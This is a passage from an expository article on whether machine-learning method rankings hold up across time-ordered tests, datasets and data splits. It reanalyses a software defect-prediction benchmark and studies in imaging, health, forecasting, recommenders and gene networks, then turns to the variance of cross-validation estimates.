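The F-score's standard deviation exceeds the paper's 0.05 limit for all five methods in every configuration, while all five stay within the limit for AUC. Results are mixed for MCC and the G-measure, with Nam15 usually the steadiest.

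Bangash and colleagues ranked the methods by their average score over the four metrics. A method's score on each metric was 1 minus the share of the other methods that ranked above it.

| Method | Cross-validation | CC | IC | CI | II | Standard deviation of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.24–0.37 |
| Ma12 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.99–1.07 |
| Amasaki15 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.88–0.99 |
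| CamargoCruz09 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.86–1.07 |
| Watanabe08 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.08–1.15 |

The last column shows how much a method's rank varied across the tests within one configuration. Bangash and colleagues conclude that every method's rank is unstable except Nam15's.

They also tested whether the time-ordered scores differ from the cross-validated ones, using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two groups of scores by their order. The difference was significant at the 1% level for 13 of the 20 combinations of method and metric. The effects were small or negligible by Cliff's delta, the probability that a random score from one group is higher than a random score from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. A "small" delta is at most 0.33, and at that limit a random score from the higher group would exceed one from the other group about two times in three.

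Time travel did not inflate the results much in this experiment. The F-scores were between 0.005 and 0.044 lower when models learned only from the past, but the MCC of two methods was higher. CamargoCruz09 had the largest differences. Its cross-validated AUC was 0.468 and its MCC was −0.086, both worse than guessing. That is strange for the benchmark's leading method, so there may be a problem with that part of the re-run.

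### Which reversals matter

Nam15's F-score was more than 0.11 higher than any other method's, and the other four were within 0.03 of each other. In the CC configuration, Nam15 averaged 0.491 and Watanabe08 0.379, with standard deviations of 0.070 and 0.089. If the scores are normally distributed, the variance formula for a paired difference implies that Watanabe08 would score higher than Nam15 in about 16% of tests if their scores were uncorrelated, and in about 0.3% if the correlation were 0.9. Watanabe08 and Ma12 were only 0.003 apart, so each would beat the other in about half the tests whatever the correlation.

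The ranks fit this calculation. If Nam15 was always first or second, its rank's standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.37 means it came second in roughly 6% to 16% of tests. If we assigned the other four places at random in each test, each method's rank would have a standard deviation of 1.12. The four weaker methods had standard deviations between 0.86 and 1.15, close to that value. We would expect this from four methods that are about equally good on this data, with or without a change over time.

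Even the reordering between configurations depends on how one calculates the ranks. Applying the paper's formula to its published mean scores gives a more stable order. Nam15 is again first and CamargoCruz09 last in all four configurations, but Ma12 is now second in all four. Only Amasaki15 and Watanabe08 change places, and they tie in configuration II. The published ranks probably come from ranking the methods in every test and then averaging, which puts adjacent methods a full rank apart whether their scores differ by 0.001 or 0.1.

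Ranks in the middle of the table also depend on the metric. Watanabe08 is second on the F-score and the G-measure but fourth on MCC and AUC. Averaging the ranks hides this difference, and a slight change in one metric can move a method up or down a place in the averaged ranking.

Nam15's lead is a more solid result, but it applies only to this experiment. The same method ranked at the bottom of the benchmark, which used more datasets and chose the best learning algorithm for each method. The original paper on Nam15 presents it as a way to predict defects in data without labels. Because it creates its own labels, it depends less on the bug records in its training window, which may explain its steadiness across windows.

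### What the 0.05 threshold measures

The threshold comes from earlier studies that counted a gain of 0.02 in AUC or 0.05 in F-score as an important improvement. Those gains are differences between two methods, but Bangash and colleagues apply the threshold to the spread of one method's scores. They don't report the standard deviation of the paired difference between methods in their tables, although the order of the methods depends on that difference.

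The threshold is also not equally strict for every metric. AUC looks stable partly because its useful range is only 0.5 to 1. Amasaki15's average AUC of 0.571 is 0.071 above chance, so a standard deviation of 0.04 is more than half of the method's advantage over guessing. Rescaling AUC so that chance is 0 and perfect is 1 doubles every standard deviation. Nam15 would then still pass in all four configurations and Ma12 in one, but every other result would fail.

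The F-score has the opposite problem, because it also changes with the share of positives. Nam15's F-score fell from above 0.8 at one split point to about 0.35 at the next, and the paper presents this as a sign of instability. The change in the share of defective classes between two successive early releases could cause such a drop by itself, since 92% of the classes in Log4j 1.2 are defective and only 15% of those in Xalan 2.4 are.

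### Overlapping windows and tiny releases

Many of the tests reuse the same releases. In the II configuration, the split after bucket 5 uses buckets 7 to 19 for testing, and the next split uses buckets 8 to 19, so they share 12 buckets. The 976 scores for each method come from at most 43 releases. This overlap makes the scores from neighbouring tests similar, so their standard deviation understates how much separate periods differ. It also makes the Wilcoxon p-values too small, because the Wilcoxon test assumes independent scores.

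The spread of scores across test windows depends on how many releases each window contains, because an average over ten releases is steadier than a score from one. The cross-validated F-scores had standard deviations of 0.132 to 0.179, against less than 0.1 in the time-ordered tests. Bangash and colleagues take this as a sign that the time-ordered ranks are more reliable, but some or all of the reduction may come from averaging over releases. Nam15 had the largest spread of the five methods under cross-validation and the smallest in the time-ordered tests, so which method is most stable also depends on the evaluation design.

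Small releases add noise because each release counts equally in the average. Forrest 0.6 has six classes, one of them defective, so a model gets an F-score of 0 if it misses that class and 1 if it finds it with no false alarms. Forrest 0.6 was the only release in its six-month bucket, so some of the experiment's windows test models on only six classes. By contrast, June 2007 alone had six releases with 1,782 classes.

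Some of the dates look wrong too. The paper's table gives the same date for Ant 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, for POI 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and for Camel 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Projects rarely release three or four successive versions in one day, so these may be the dates when somebody copied the code into a new repository. If so, some releases belong in earlier buckets, and a model trained on releases from 2006 may have been tested on code written years earlier. The paper also mentions that its data do not record when people reported or fixed each bug, so some time travel may have remained.

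### What the extra checks settle

Bangash and colleagues considered several other explanations for the variation, starting with the changing mix of projects, since Xerces appears only in the earliest buckets and Camel only in the last ones. They split the releases into an early half and a late half and re-ran the CC configuration on each. The standard deviation of the F-score rose from between 0.07 and 0.09 to between 0.09 and 0.13. (The table also lists 1.11, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1 and is probably a misprint for 0.11.) But each half still contains different projects in different buckets, and has fewer buckets to average over. Bangash and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may come only from the smaller amount of data.

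F-scores still ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and occasionally reached 0.8, when the window size was fixed to check whether the variation came from mixing large and small windows. However, a fixed window size holds constant only the number of buckets, not the number of cases, which can be six in one bucket and more than a thousand in another.

To balance the classes, the researchers discarded random cases from the larger class until both were the same size, then re-ran the CC configuration. The spread grew again, to a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.13 for the F-score and 0.18 to 0.24 for MCC. Unequal classes in the training data are therefore not the whole explanation, but discarding cases also makes the data smaller and the scores noisier. Balancing the test releases too would have shrunk Forrest 0.6 to two cases.

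None of these checks separates the effect of time from the effect of the projects. Every window contains a different set of projects, so the performance of a method that suits Lucene better than POI will seem to change with time. The wide spread under cross-validation, which ignores dates, suggests that differences between releases can produce much of the variation without any drift. Shuffling the release dates at random and repeating the whole experiment would test this directly. If the spread stayed the same, time would not be its cause. The paper acknowledges that time may not be the main factor, and lists noise in the data, the types of project, the development process and the methods themselves as alternatives.

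### Labels that change after the test

Future knowledge can also leak into a test through the labels, even when the cases are in date order. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), a thesis on AI in secure software engineering, notes that a file can be labeled "defective" only after someone has fixed the bug in it, and that bugs can lie dormant for months or years. Until the fix, the file looks clean. The six-month gap in the Bangash experiment would miss bugs that were fixed later than that.

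In *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025) rebuilt four datasets of security vulnerabilities so that each year's training data contained only what people knew at the time. In the OpenSSL dataset, code wrongly believed to be safe made up about a third of the data on average. They trained five detectors on each year's data and tested them on two sets, one with vulnerabilities already known in the training year and one with those published the following year. For three of the detectors, recall differed significantly between the two sets.

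When they put the wrongly trusted code back into the test data with its old "safe" label, precision dropped because the detectors flagged most of it as vulnerable. The detectors were right, but the labels were corrected only later. A method's score for a window can therefore change after the window has closed, and the ranking can change too if one method finds more of the undiscovered bugs than another.

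Paramitha and colleagues also tested whether the models improved steadily as training data accumulated. Only one of their 40 trend tests was significant, and they conclude that most of the models are not learning. That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The Poppler dataset had at most five yearly test sets, the last with a single case. With five points, even improvement every year could not reach their significance threshold of 0.0125, so the lack of a significant trend there is little evidence that the detectors were not learning.

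### Files that keep their labels

Training on one of a project's releases and testing on the next creates a different leak, because most files appear in both and keep the same label. *From Illusion to Insight* (2025) measured this with a rule that involves no learning. The rule copies each file's label from the previous release and labels new files clean. On six projects, its F-scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.74, and its MCC from 0.13 to 0.48. Ordinary predictors did well on files whose label stayed the same and badly on files whose label changed.

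On such data, a method that is better at memorizing old labels can rank above one that is better at finding new bugs. Bangash and colleagues avoided this by removing from the test data any project that also appeared in training.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) compares the size of a data leak with the variation between periods. Its model predicts when developers will remove a line of code, which is a different task from finding bugs, but the data have the same structure. Concordance, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order, was 0.83 when the researchers assigned whole files at random to training or test data, and 0.72 when they trained on the past and tested on the future. Lines in different files often came from the same edit and disappeared together, so the random split leaked information about the test lines into the training data.

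The leak added about 0.11 to concordance, but the forward test's results varied by more than that. Across five cutoff dates, concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were removing code. For predicting whether a line would be revised, the range across the same cutoffs was only 0.70 to 0.76. A single forward test would therefore have been a fair guide only for predicting revisions. The paper recommends testing at several cutoffs and reporting the spread.

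### Rankings in time-ordered tests since 2025

Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues (2026), in *KG-Commit*, compared seven methods for predicting which commits (sets of code changes that a developer submits together) introduce bugs. They processed the commits of 11 open-source projects in order, made each prediction using only earlier information, and revealed the true labels after a delay. Their own method, KG-Commit, keeps a database of how a project's files, authors and changes are connected. Another method, LApredict, uses only the number of added lines. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F-scores for the buggy and the clean class.

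| Method | Mean of 11 projects | Hive | Spark | Zeppelin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Commit | 0.704 | 0.666 | 0.624 | 0.648 |
| JITLine | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.639 | 0.628 |
| Random forest | 0.649 | 0.635 | 0.570 | 0.635 |
| LApredict | 0.637 | 0.488 | 0.616 | 0.700 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.636 | 0.645 | 0.565 | 0.601 |
| DeepJIT (a neural network) | 0.618 | 0.631 | 0.493 | 0.521 |
| Logistic regression | 0.579 | 0.566 | 0.532 | 0.466 |

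KG-Commit had the highest score on eight of the 11 projects. On Cassandra, one of the other three, the margin was only 0.001. KG-Commit's advantage over JITLine was significant for macro-F1 (p = 0.005) but not for AUC (p = 0.067).

As in the Bangash study, the leader is fairly clear, but the order among methods with similar averages depends on the test data. LApredict and gradient-boosted trees have almost identical averages, and LApredict beats gradient-boosted trees on six projects and loses on five. LApredict ranks first of the seven methods on Zeppelin and last on Hive. But each project contributes one score for its whole history, so these reversals between projects do not show whether the order changes over time.

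*Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2026) updates a language model as new vulnerabilities appear and tests it on the next period. Across monthly windows between 2018 and 2024, the model's F-score averaged 0.654 with a standard deviation of 0.054, so it would narrowly count as unstable by the 0.05 rule. The paper attributes the spread to monthly changes in the kinds of vulnerability that people disclose, but some of it must also be sampling noise. To compare ways of updating the model, the paper uses 37 two-month windows, about twice as many as the split points in the Bangash experiment.

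## Do rankings hold up in other fields?

In the defect-prediction experiments, a clear leader usually kept its place, while methods with similar scores changed order from test to test. Studies in other fields report results ranging from near-perfect agreement between rankings to complete reversals. Much of this variation comes from what each study changed between its rankings (the test cases, the task or the definition of a right answer) and from how far apart its methods were at the start.

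### Image classification

The classic evidence for stable rankings comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which computer-vision researchers competed throughout the 2010s. They had tuned their models against the same test images for years, so some models' rankings might have depended on quirks of those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected new test images and scored existing models on them.

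On one of the new test sets, all 13 of the original top models had lower top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right label is among a model's five best guesses), by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points. But no model moved more than one place in the ranking. Only four of the 78 pairs of models changed order, and the two models in each of those pairs had been within about 0.1 points of each other on the original images. The new images were harder for every model by a similar amount, so the added difficulty cancels out when we compare models.

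This experiment scored existing models, so it doesn't show whether the methods would keep their order after retraining. ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size, provides better evidence. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt reports that when researchers trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This fits his argument that rankings carry over between datasets better than scores do.

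*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that accuracy depends heavily on where the images come from, but that models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image benchmarks, so it is safer to infer the models' order than their accuracy. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes the same pattern across classical benchmarks.

*SHELF* (2026) compared 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, at classifying books by subject. The rank correlation between two collections of real books was 0.958. The researchers also tested whether a synthetic collection would rank the models as the real ones do. Before running three of the four versions of the task, they decided that the synthetic collection would succeed if, in at least three versions, its correlation with both real collections was at least 0.6 with an interval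 above zero. All four versions passed. A correlation of 0.6 still allows many changes of order, and language models often move much further when the task changes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), they typically moved six or seven places between tests of common sense and the tasks those tests should predict.

### Twelve methods on hospital records

Pollet and McDermott (2026) varied both the patients and the task in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*. They used AI coding agents to rebuild 12 methods in a common framework and compared them on two hospital databases, MIMIC-IV (364,627 patients) and NWICU (25,923 patients). For each database they wrote ten clinical tasks, such as predicting whether an intensive-care patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They also generated ten random tasks. Each random task was to predict whether an arbitrary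 event from the records, such as a diet order, would happen within an arbitrary period.

Averaging each method's AUC over ten tasks gives four rankings of the same 12 methods. Any two of these rankings put 76% to 92% of the 66 pairs of methods in the same order, compared with about 50% for two random rankings. The table shows the ranks of seven of the methods.

| Method | MIMIC-IV, random tasks | MIMIC-IV, clinical tasks | NWICU, random tasks | NWICU, clinical tasks |
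|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab-large (boosted trees, millions of inputs) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MEDS-EIC-AR (pretrained neural network) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MOTOR-FT (pretrained neural network) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| RETAIN (neural network from 2016) | 6 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| ICU-XGBoost (boosted trees, few inputs) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| TECO (neural network) | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| BEHRT (neural network, mainly diagnoses) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

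Even the leading method is not ahead everywhere. On MIMIC-IV's random tasks, MEDS-Tab-large and MOTOR-FT have the same average AUC to four decimal places (0.9514), but MOTOR-FT has the higher AUC on seven of the ten tasks.

Rankings from single tasks are less reliable than rankings from averages. On random tasks, 8.3% of the comparisons on MIMIC-IV and 10.9% of those on NWICU disagreed with the order from the ten-task average. On clinical tasks, the figures were 15.2% and 16.7%. The interaction between method and task made up about 24% of the variance in AUC on clinical tasks and less than 10% on random ones.

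Pollet and McDermott trained each method only once per task, so some of this interaction must be noise from retraining and from the choice of test patients. Test-set size may account for part of the difference between clinical and random tasks on NWICU, where the smaller class had a median of 160 cases on clinical tasks and 323 on random ones. It is a less likely explanation on MIMIC-IV, where the medians were 656 and 560.

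Some of the reversals also repeat in different patients, which noise would rarely produce. ICU-XGBoost is much better than RETAIN at predicting a low platelet count, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.75 on MIMIC-IV and 0.90 against 0.70 on NWICU. But RETAIN is better at predicting readmission within 30 days, with 0.74 against 0.66 on MIMIC-IV and 0.68 against 0.62 on NWICU. BEHRT is last in all four rankings but fifth of 12 at predicting death within 90 days of discharge on MIMIC-IV. That test set contains 2,755 deaths, so the standard error of the AUC is about 0.004.

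Pollet and McDermott tested for such patterns more generally, using six clinical tasks that both databases share. The average Kendall's tau between the two databases' rankings was 0.60 when the task was the same and 0.44 when it was a different one of the six (p = 0.02). But the average over all mismatched pairs of tasks was 0.55, and the difference from 0.60 could easily be due to chance.

They also had a hypothesis about why two of the methods change places. MEDS-EIC-AR is pretrained to predict the next event in a patient's record, while MOTOR is pretrained to predict the time until certain events, so MOTOR should do relatively better on tasks that look further ahead. On NWICU, the correlation between the length of the prediction period and MOTOR's advantage was 0.80 across ten random tasks. On MIMIC-IV it was 0.48, which was not statistically significant.

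### A live forecasting benchmark

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much less stability. Its benchmark continuously collects public data such as river flow, air quality and Bitcoin prices. Each model has to submit its forecasts before the outcomes exist, so it can't have seen them in training. The main results cover 12 forecasters on ten datasets in June 2026. Eight are foundation models, which are trained on many kinds of time series and can forecast a new series without further training. The other four are classical statistical methods.

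Wen and colleagues ranked the models by CRPS, an error measure for forecasts that assign probabilities to possible outcomes. For a forecast of a single value, it equals the absolute error. Over four consecutive weekly snapshots, the lead passed among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. They take this as evidence that no model can dominate a live benchmark for long.

The changes of leader are also what we would expect from four equally good models. If each had a one-in-four chance of leading in any week, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least three of them led during the four weeks. The paper does not test whether the weekly gaps were larger than noise. Its June results suggest that some gaps were small. On RMSE, a measure of error in single-value forecasts, the four best models had average ranks between 3.3 and 4.7 across the ten datasets. If all 12 models were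 equally good and the datasets independent, the difference between two models' average ranks would have a standard deviation of 1.6.

The paper's other main result is a reversal between its June ranking and three conventional benchmarks with fixed test data. Chronos-2 led all three of those, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. In the June ranking, Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 were at the top, and Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were at the bottom of the foundation models. But the detailed results suggest that the models did not all face the same test:

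| Model | Percentage error, Bitcoin price | CRPS, Bitcoin price | Variation in squared error, San Francisco airport temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.0% | 0.112 | 27.0 |
| TiRex | 1.0% | 0.118 | 27.4 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.0% | 0.099 | 26.1 |
| Seasonal naive (repeats the last cycle) | 1.5% | 0.100 | 25.7 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.8% | 0.008 | 0.7 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.1% | 0.010 | 1.0 |
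| TabPFN-TS | 1.0% | 0.010 | 0.7 |

All seven models have similar percentage errors on the Bitcoin price, but the CRPS of the first four is about ten times that of the other three. Forecasting skill probably doesn't explain the gap, because the gap is about the same for a modern neural network and a rule that repeats old values. The standard deviation of squared error over time, in the last column, is also almost the same for the first four models, which could happen if they all had to forecast the same few bad days and the other three did not. Models can join the benchmark at different times and are scored only on later outcomes. Differences in test periods or in the scaling of the scores could therefore have produced much of the reversal, although the paper says that it compares models only on forecasts they share.

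The weekly snapshots support the same conclusion, since three of the four weekly leaders are the models that lead the conventional benchmarks. Wen and colleagues instead attribute the reversal to robustness against drift, because Moirai-2.0 had both the best CRPS and the steadiest errors. But Toto-1.0, which was second on CRPS, had the least steady errors of all 12 models.

### Changing the split

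A ranking can also depend on how researchers split their data into training and test sets. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of testing recommender systems, which predict what a user will buy, watch or play next. Of 75 recent conference papers, 77% used the leave-one-out split, which holds out each user's last action. These actions fall on different dates, so the split allows time travel, as cross-validation did in the defect-prediction benchmark. A global temporal split avoids this by training on everything before one date and testing on what follows.

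Researchers who use a temporal split still have to decide which of a user's later actions the model should predict. Gusak and colleagues consider predicting every later action in turn the most realistic choice. They trained 320 versions of three neural recommenders on each of eight datasets, ranked the versions under this choice and under others, and measured how closely the other rankings matched this one. They ranked the versions by NDCG@10, which is higher when the item the user actually chose is nearer the top of a list of ten recommendations.

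| Test rule | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| One random action after the cut-off | 0.91 | 5% |
| Last action after the cut-off | 0.83 | 9% |
| Leave-one-out split | 0.71 | 15% |
| First action after the cut-off | 0.62 | 19% |
| All actions after the cut-off, as one set | 0.43 | 29% |

The first row gives a rough estimate of noise. Testing on a random action measures the same thing as averaging over all actions, only less precisely, so most of the 5% of pairs reversed there should be due to chance. The leave-one-out split reverses three times as many pairs. Noise from the choice of test users is harder to judge because the temporal rules all use largely the same users.

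Another reason the last two rows differ from the reference is that they pose a different problem. In the MovieLens-1M dataset of film ratings, the median time between a user's last action before the cut-off and their first action after it was 83 days, compared with 22 seconds under the reference rule. Predicting what someone will watch after a months-long break is harder than predicting the next film in one sitting, and a different system may be best at it.

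Gusak and colleagues also ranked the best version of each recommender, along with a simple nearest-neighbour method. On MovieLens-1M, the neural network SASRec+ ranked first of the four under the reference rule but last when all later actions formed one set. The order did not change on two datasets of Amazon reviews. Small test sets do not fully explain the changes, because rankings changed on the shopping dataset YooChoose, which had 32,700 test users, as well as on MovieLens-1M, which had only 1,210. The ranking used each recommender's best test score, which favours a recommender with one version that scored well by chance.

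Even with the test data fixed, the ranking of methods can depend on how researchers divide the earlier data. TabReD is a benchmark of industrial data tables in which the test cases come later than the training cases. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) compares two ways of choosing the validation data, which researchers use to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. A temporal split reserves the most recent cases for validation, so the model learns only from older ones, while a random split ignores dates.

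With the temporal split, methods that predict by looking up similar training cases fell behind decision trees and some simple neural networks. With the random split, most methods improved, the look-up methods most of all, and the ranking was closer to the one researchers usually find on data without drift. When Cai and Ye moved the training period closer to the test period, keeping the validation and test data the same, the models did better. Outdated training data therefore explain part of the lower performance under the temporal split, and a ranking on TabReD with that split partly measures how well each method predicts from old data.

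Cai and Ye also found that random splits gave less stable results, so a change in ranking on a single random split could be due to chance. They designed a temporal split with a shorter gap before the test period, which performed about as well as the random split and was more stable. Their main comparison gives each method's average improvement over a basic neural network. These averages can show that a group of methods benefits from a split, but not whether two methods with similar averages really changed order.

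### Gene networks

Biologists use measurements of gene activity to work out which genes switch others on or off. In *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, Kendiukhov (2026) reused existing results for six methods for doing this in kidney, lung and immune tissue, and counted how often two methods swapped order when one part of the test changed.

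| What changed | Reversals | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which gene pairs count in the score | 22 of 135 | 16.3% | 11.0–23.4% |
| The tissue | 26 of 135 | 19.3% | 13.5–26.7% |
| Which database counts as the truth | 34 of 106 | 32.1% | 24.0–41.5% |
| How gene names are matched | 0 of 165 | 0% | 0–2.3% |

The last row is weak evidence of stability. Changing the name matching altered the average F-score by only 0.00004, so the order was unlikely to change.

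To check whether the rankings contained any information, Kendiukhov shuffled the methods' scores 5,000 times. The shuffled scores reversed 50% of pairs on average, compared with 16.3% in the real data. The rankings are therefore far from random, but this test can't show whether the 16.3% came from noise or from real changes in which method was better. Repeated runs could separate the two, but the study had only summary results. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the 135 comparisons as independent when they come from only 15 pairs of methods. Some of the six methods are random baselines, so any comparison between two of them is meaningless.

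The study attributes the reversals to changes in how well the methods tell real links from false ones, not to changes in the share of positives. It writes the gap between two methods as b × g, where b is the share of positives among the gene pairs and g is the gap divided by b. In every reversal, the change in g worked against the method that had been ahead. But that is true by definition, because b is always positive and the gap can change sign only if g does. A change in b could also cause the change in g. Brabec and colleagues showed that two classifiers can swap places on PR-AUC, the type of score Kendiukhov gives as an example, purely because positives become rarer.

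Kendiukhov tried to predict the reversals by flagging pairs of methods whose original gap was small, with a threshold set on the other two tissues. We calculate from the published precision and recall that the rule flagged 59 of the 135 pairs, and that 14 of those (24%) reversed, compared with 11% of the others. Reversals were more common among pairs with small gaps, but eight of the 22 reversals were between methods whose gap was above the threshold.

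### Why some orders hold

Noise alone can produce reversal rates like these, and how many it produces depends on how far apart the methods are. Suppose the methods' true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s and never change. Each method's score in a window also includes independent noise with standard deviation e. The share of pairs that change order between two windows is then

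reversal rate = arccos(r) / π, where r = s² / (s² + e²)

| Spread of true scores (s) | Reversals with noise of 0.03 | Reversals with noise of 0.015 (four times the test data) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 13% |
| 0.10 | 13% | 7% |

In the gene-network study, noise about 0.4 times the spread would be enough to produce the 16% reversal rate, and noise about 0.9 times the spread would be enough to produce the 32% rate. Without an estimate of the noise, we can't tell how much of either rate reflects real changes.

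The same formula helps explain why ImageNet's order was so stable even though its best models were close together. The 13 models spanned only 1.6 percentage points on the original images, but the new test set was large (about 10,000 images, judging by the width of its confidence intervals), and the models' scores fell together. The gaps can be much smaller in long-term forecasting. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) gives the example of three recent methods whose errors on a standard dataset are 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312.

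A wide spread can also make a ranking look more stable than it is among the methods worth considering, because weak baselines raise the agreement rate. In the hospital study, agreement was lowest, at 76%, between the clinical and random tasks on NWICU. Without the three methods that came last in every ranking, agreement on the remaining 36 pairs falls to 58%.

The top two methods also hold their places in these two rankings, so almost all of the disagreement is among the seven in the middle. Of the 21 pairs these seven form, 15 change order, compared with only one of the other 45 pairs. The seven methods have average AUCs between 0.72 and 0.76 on the clinical tasks, and between 0.73 and 0.81 on the random ones. Random orders would produce only 10 or 11 reversals among 21 pairs. The higher count, together with the repeated differences between RETAIN and ICU-XGBoost, suggests that some of these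 methods really do suit different tasks. A hospital choosing between those two would learn little from the overall 76% agreement, and much more from their results on the task it has in mind.

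## What does splitting the data repeatedly buy?

A researcher with 1,000 labelled cases often can't get more, but can split the same cases differently and train again. Many researchers don't do this. Eve and colleagues cite a review of 10,963 healthcare studies that used machine learning, in which fewer than 14% of the studies reported cross-validation. Repeating the split makes the average score more precise, but only up to a limit set by the 1,000 cases. It is also easy to mistake a precise average for certainty about which method is better.

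### Four ways to split a dataset

In a single hold-out, we set aside 200 of the 1,000 cases at random, train on the other 800 and score the model on the 200. The result depends on which 200 we drew.

Five-fold cross-validation uses every case for testing:

1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into five groups, or folds, of 200.
2. Train a model on four folds and score it on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each fold has been the test set once.
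4. Average the five scores.

K-fold cross-validation is the same procedure with K folds. With K = 1,000 it becomes leave-one-out, which tests on one case at a time. Repeated K-fold reshuffles the cases and runs the whole procedure again. Monte Carlo cross-validation draws a new random test set of 200 cases each time, independently of the earlier draws.

| Design | Models trained | Times each case is in a test set |
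|---|---|---|
| Single hold-out | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Five-fold | 5 | 1 |
| Five-fold, repeated 4 times | 20 | 4 |
| Monte Carlo, 20 splits | 20 | 4 on average |

The number of times a case appears in a test set varies widely around the average in the last row. About 12 of the 1,000 cases never appear, and about 32 appear eight times or more.

All four designs estimate the method's oracle score for training sets of 800 cases. A model trained on all 1,000 would usually be slightly better. To compare two methods, we give both the same splits and average the paired differences.

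### Four sources of variation

A score can change with the test cases, the training cases, the random seed or the tuning. The seed is a number that determines the random choices made in training, such as a neural network's initial weights. Tuning is the search for good settings, such as how fast the network learns.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that drawing a fresh sample of the data caused the most variance in the score, and a new initialisation caused less than half as much. They also ran three popular tuning procedures 20 times each, with up to 200 trials per run and everything else fixed. On average, rerunning the tuning caused about as much variance as a new initialisation.

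They then asked how much it helps to average 100 runs when only some of these sources vary. They compared these averages with averages of "ideal" runs, which redo everything, including the tuning. When only the initialisation varied, 100 runs were as useful as at most about two ideal runs. When only the data split varied, they were as useful as 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task. Varying everything except the tuning raised the equivalent to between 2 and 100 ideal runs. The 100 ideal runs took 1,070 hours, and the 100 runs with fixed tuning took 21 hours.

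These figures describe how precisely the average is known for one dataset. They don't account for how the average would differ on another dataset of the same size.

### Why new seeds don't remove test-case noise

Many deep-learning papers report the average score of a model trained from several seeds on one fixed split. If the test set contains several unusually difficult positives, most of the retrained models will miss them, and the average will be too low however many seeds we use.

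Eve and colleagues divide the test noise into a part that every model trained on the split shares and a part that is specific to each run. Averaging K runs leaves

shared part + (run-specific part)/K

They measured both parts on simulated regression data with 100 training cases. For ridge regression, which has no randomness, the run-specific part is zero, so 20 runs all produce the same model. For a small neural network, the run-specific part was 55% of the test noise, so even unlimited seeds would leave the other 45%.

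They also compared 20 training runs with different seeds on one split to 20 training runs on different splits. Using different splits reduced the standard deviation of the error by a further factor of 1.7 to 2.0 for every method they tried.

### The variance of an average over splits

Let s² be the variance of the score from one split, over many possible datasets, and let c be the covariance between the scores from two splits of the same dataset. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With K splits there are K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K²:

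variance of the average = [K s² + K(K − 1)c] / K² = s²/K + (K − 1)c/K

As the number of splits K grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second grows towards c, so the variance never falls below c.

Suppose s = 0.04 and the correlation between two Monte Carlo splits, c/s², is 0.2. The last column shows what we would calculate if we treated the splits as independent.

| Splits | Standard error of the average | If the splits were independent |
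|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.003 |

After 200 splits, the naive standard error is about six times too small, and the true standard error has almost reached its lower limit of √c = 0.0179.

### Why one dataset can't reveal its own error

We can't estimate both s² and c for the formula from the split scores of one dataset. Those scores tend to be too high together or too low together, and the spread between them doesn't reflect this shared error. The variance among the splits estimates s² − c, so it underestimates s² and contains no separate information about c.

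Suppose every split score has the expected value μ. The average squared score then has the expected value s² + μ², and the average product of two different scores has the expected value c + μ². If we weight the first by 1/K and the second by (K − 1)/K and add them, the expected value is the variance of the average score plus μ², because the weights add up to 1. We can't subtract μ² because we don't know μ. We also can't subtract the square of the average score, because its expected value is μ² plus the variance we want to estimate.

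Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data. In the 2003 conference version, they found that naive estimators can grossly underestimate it.

A second, independent dataset solves the problem. The product of the two averages has expected value μ², and half their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance of each average. With only one dataset, researchers have to make an assumption about c.

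### The corrected resampled t-test

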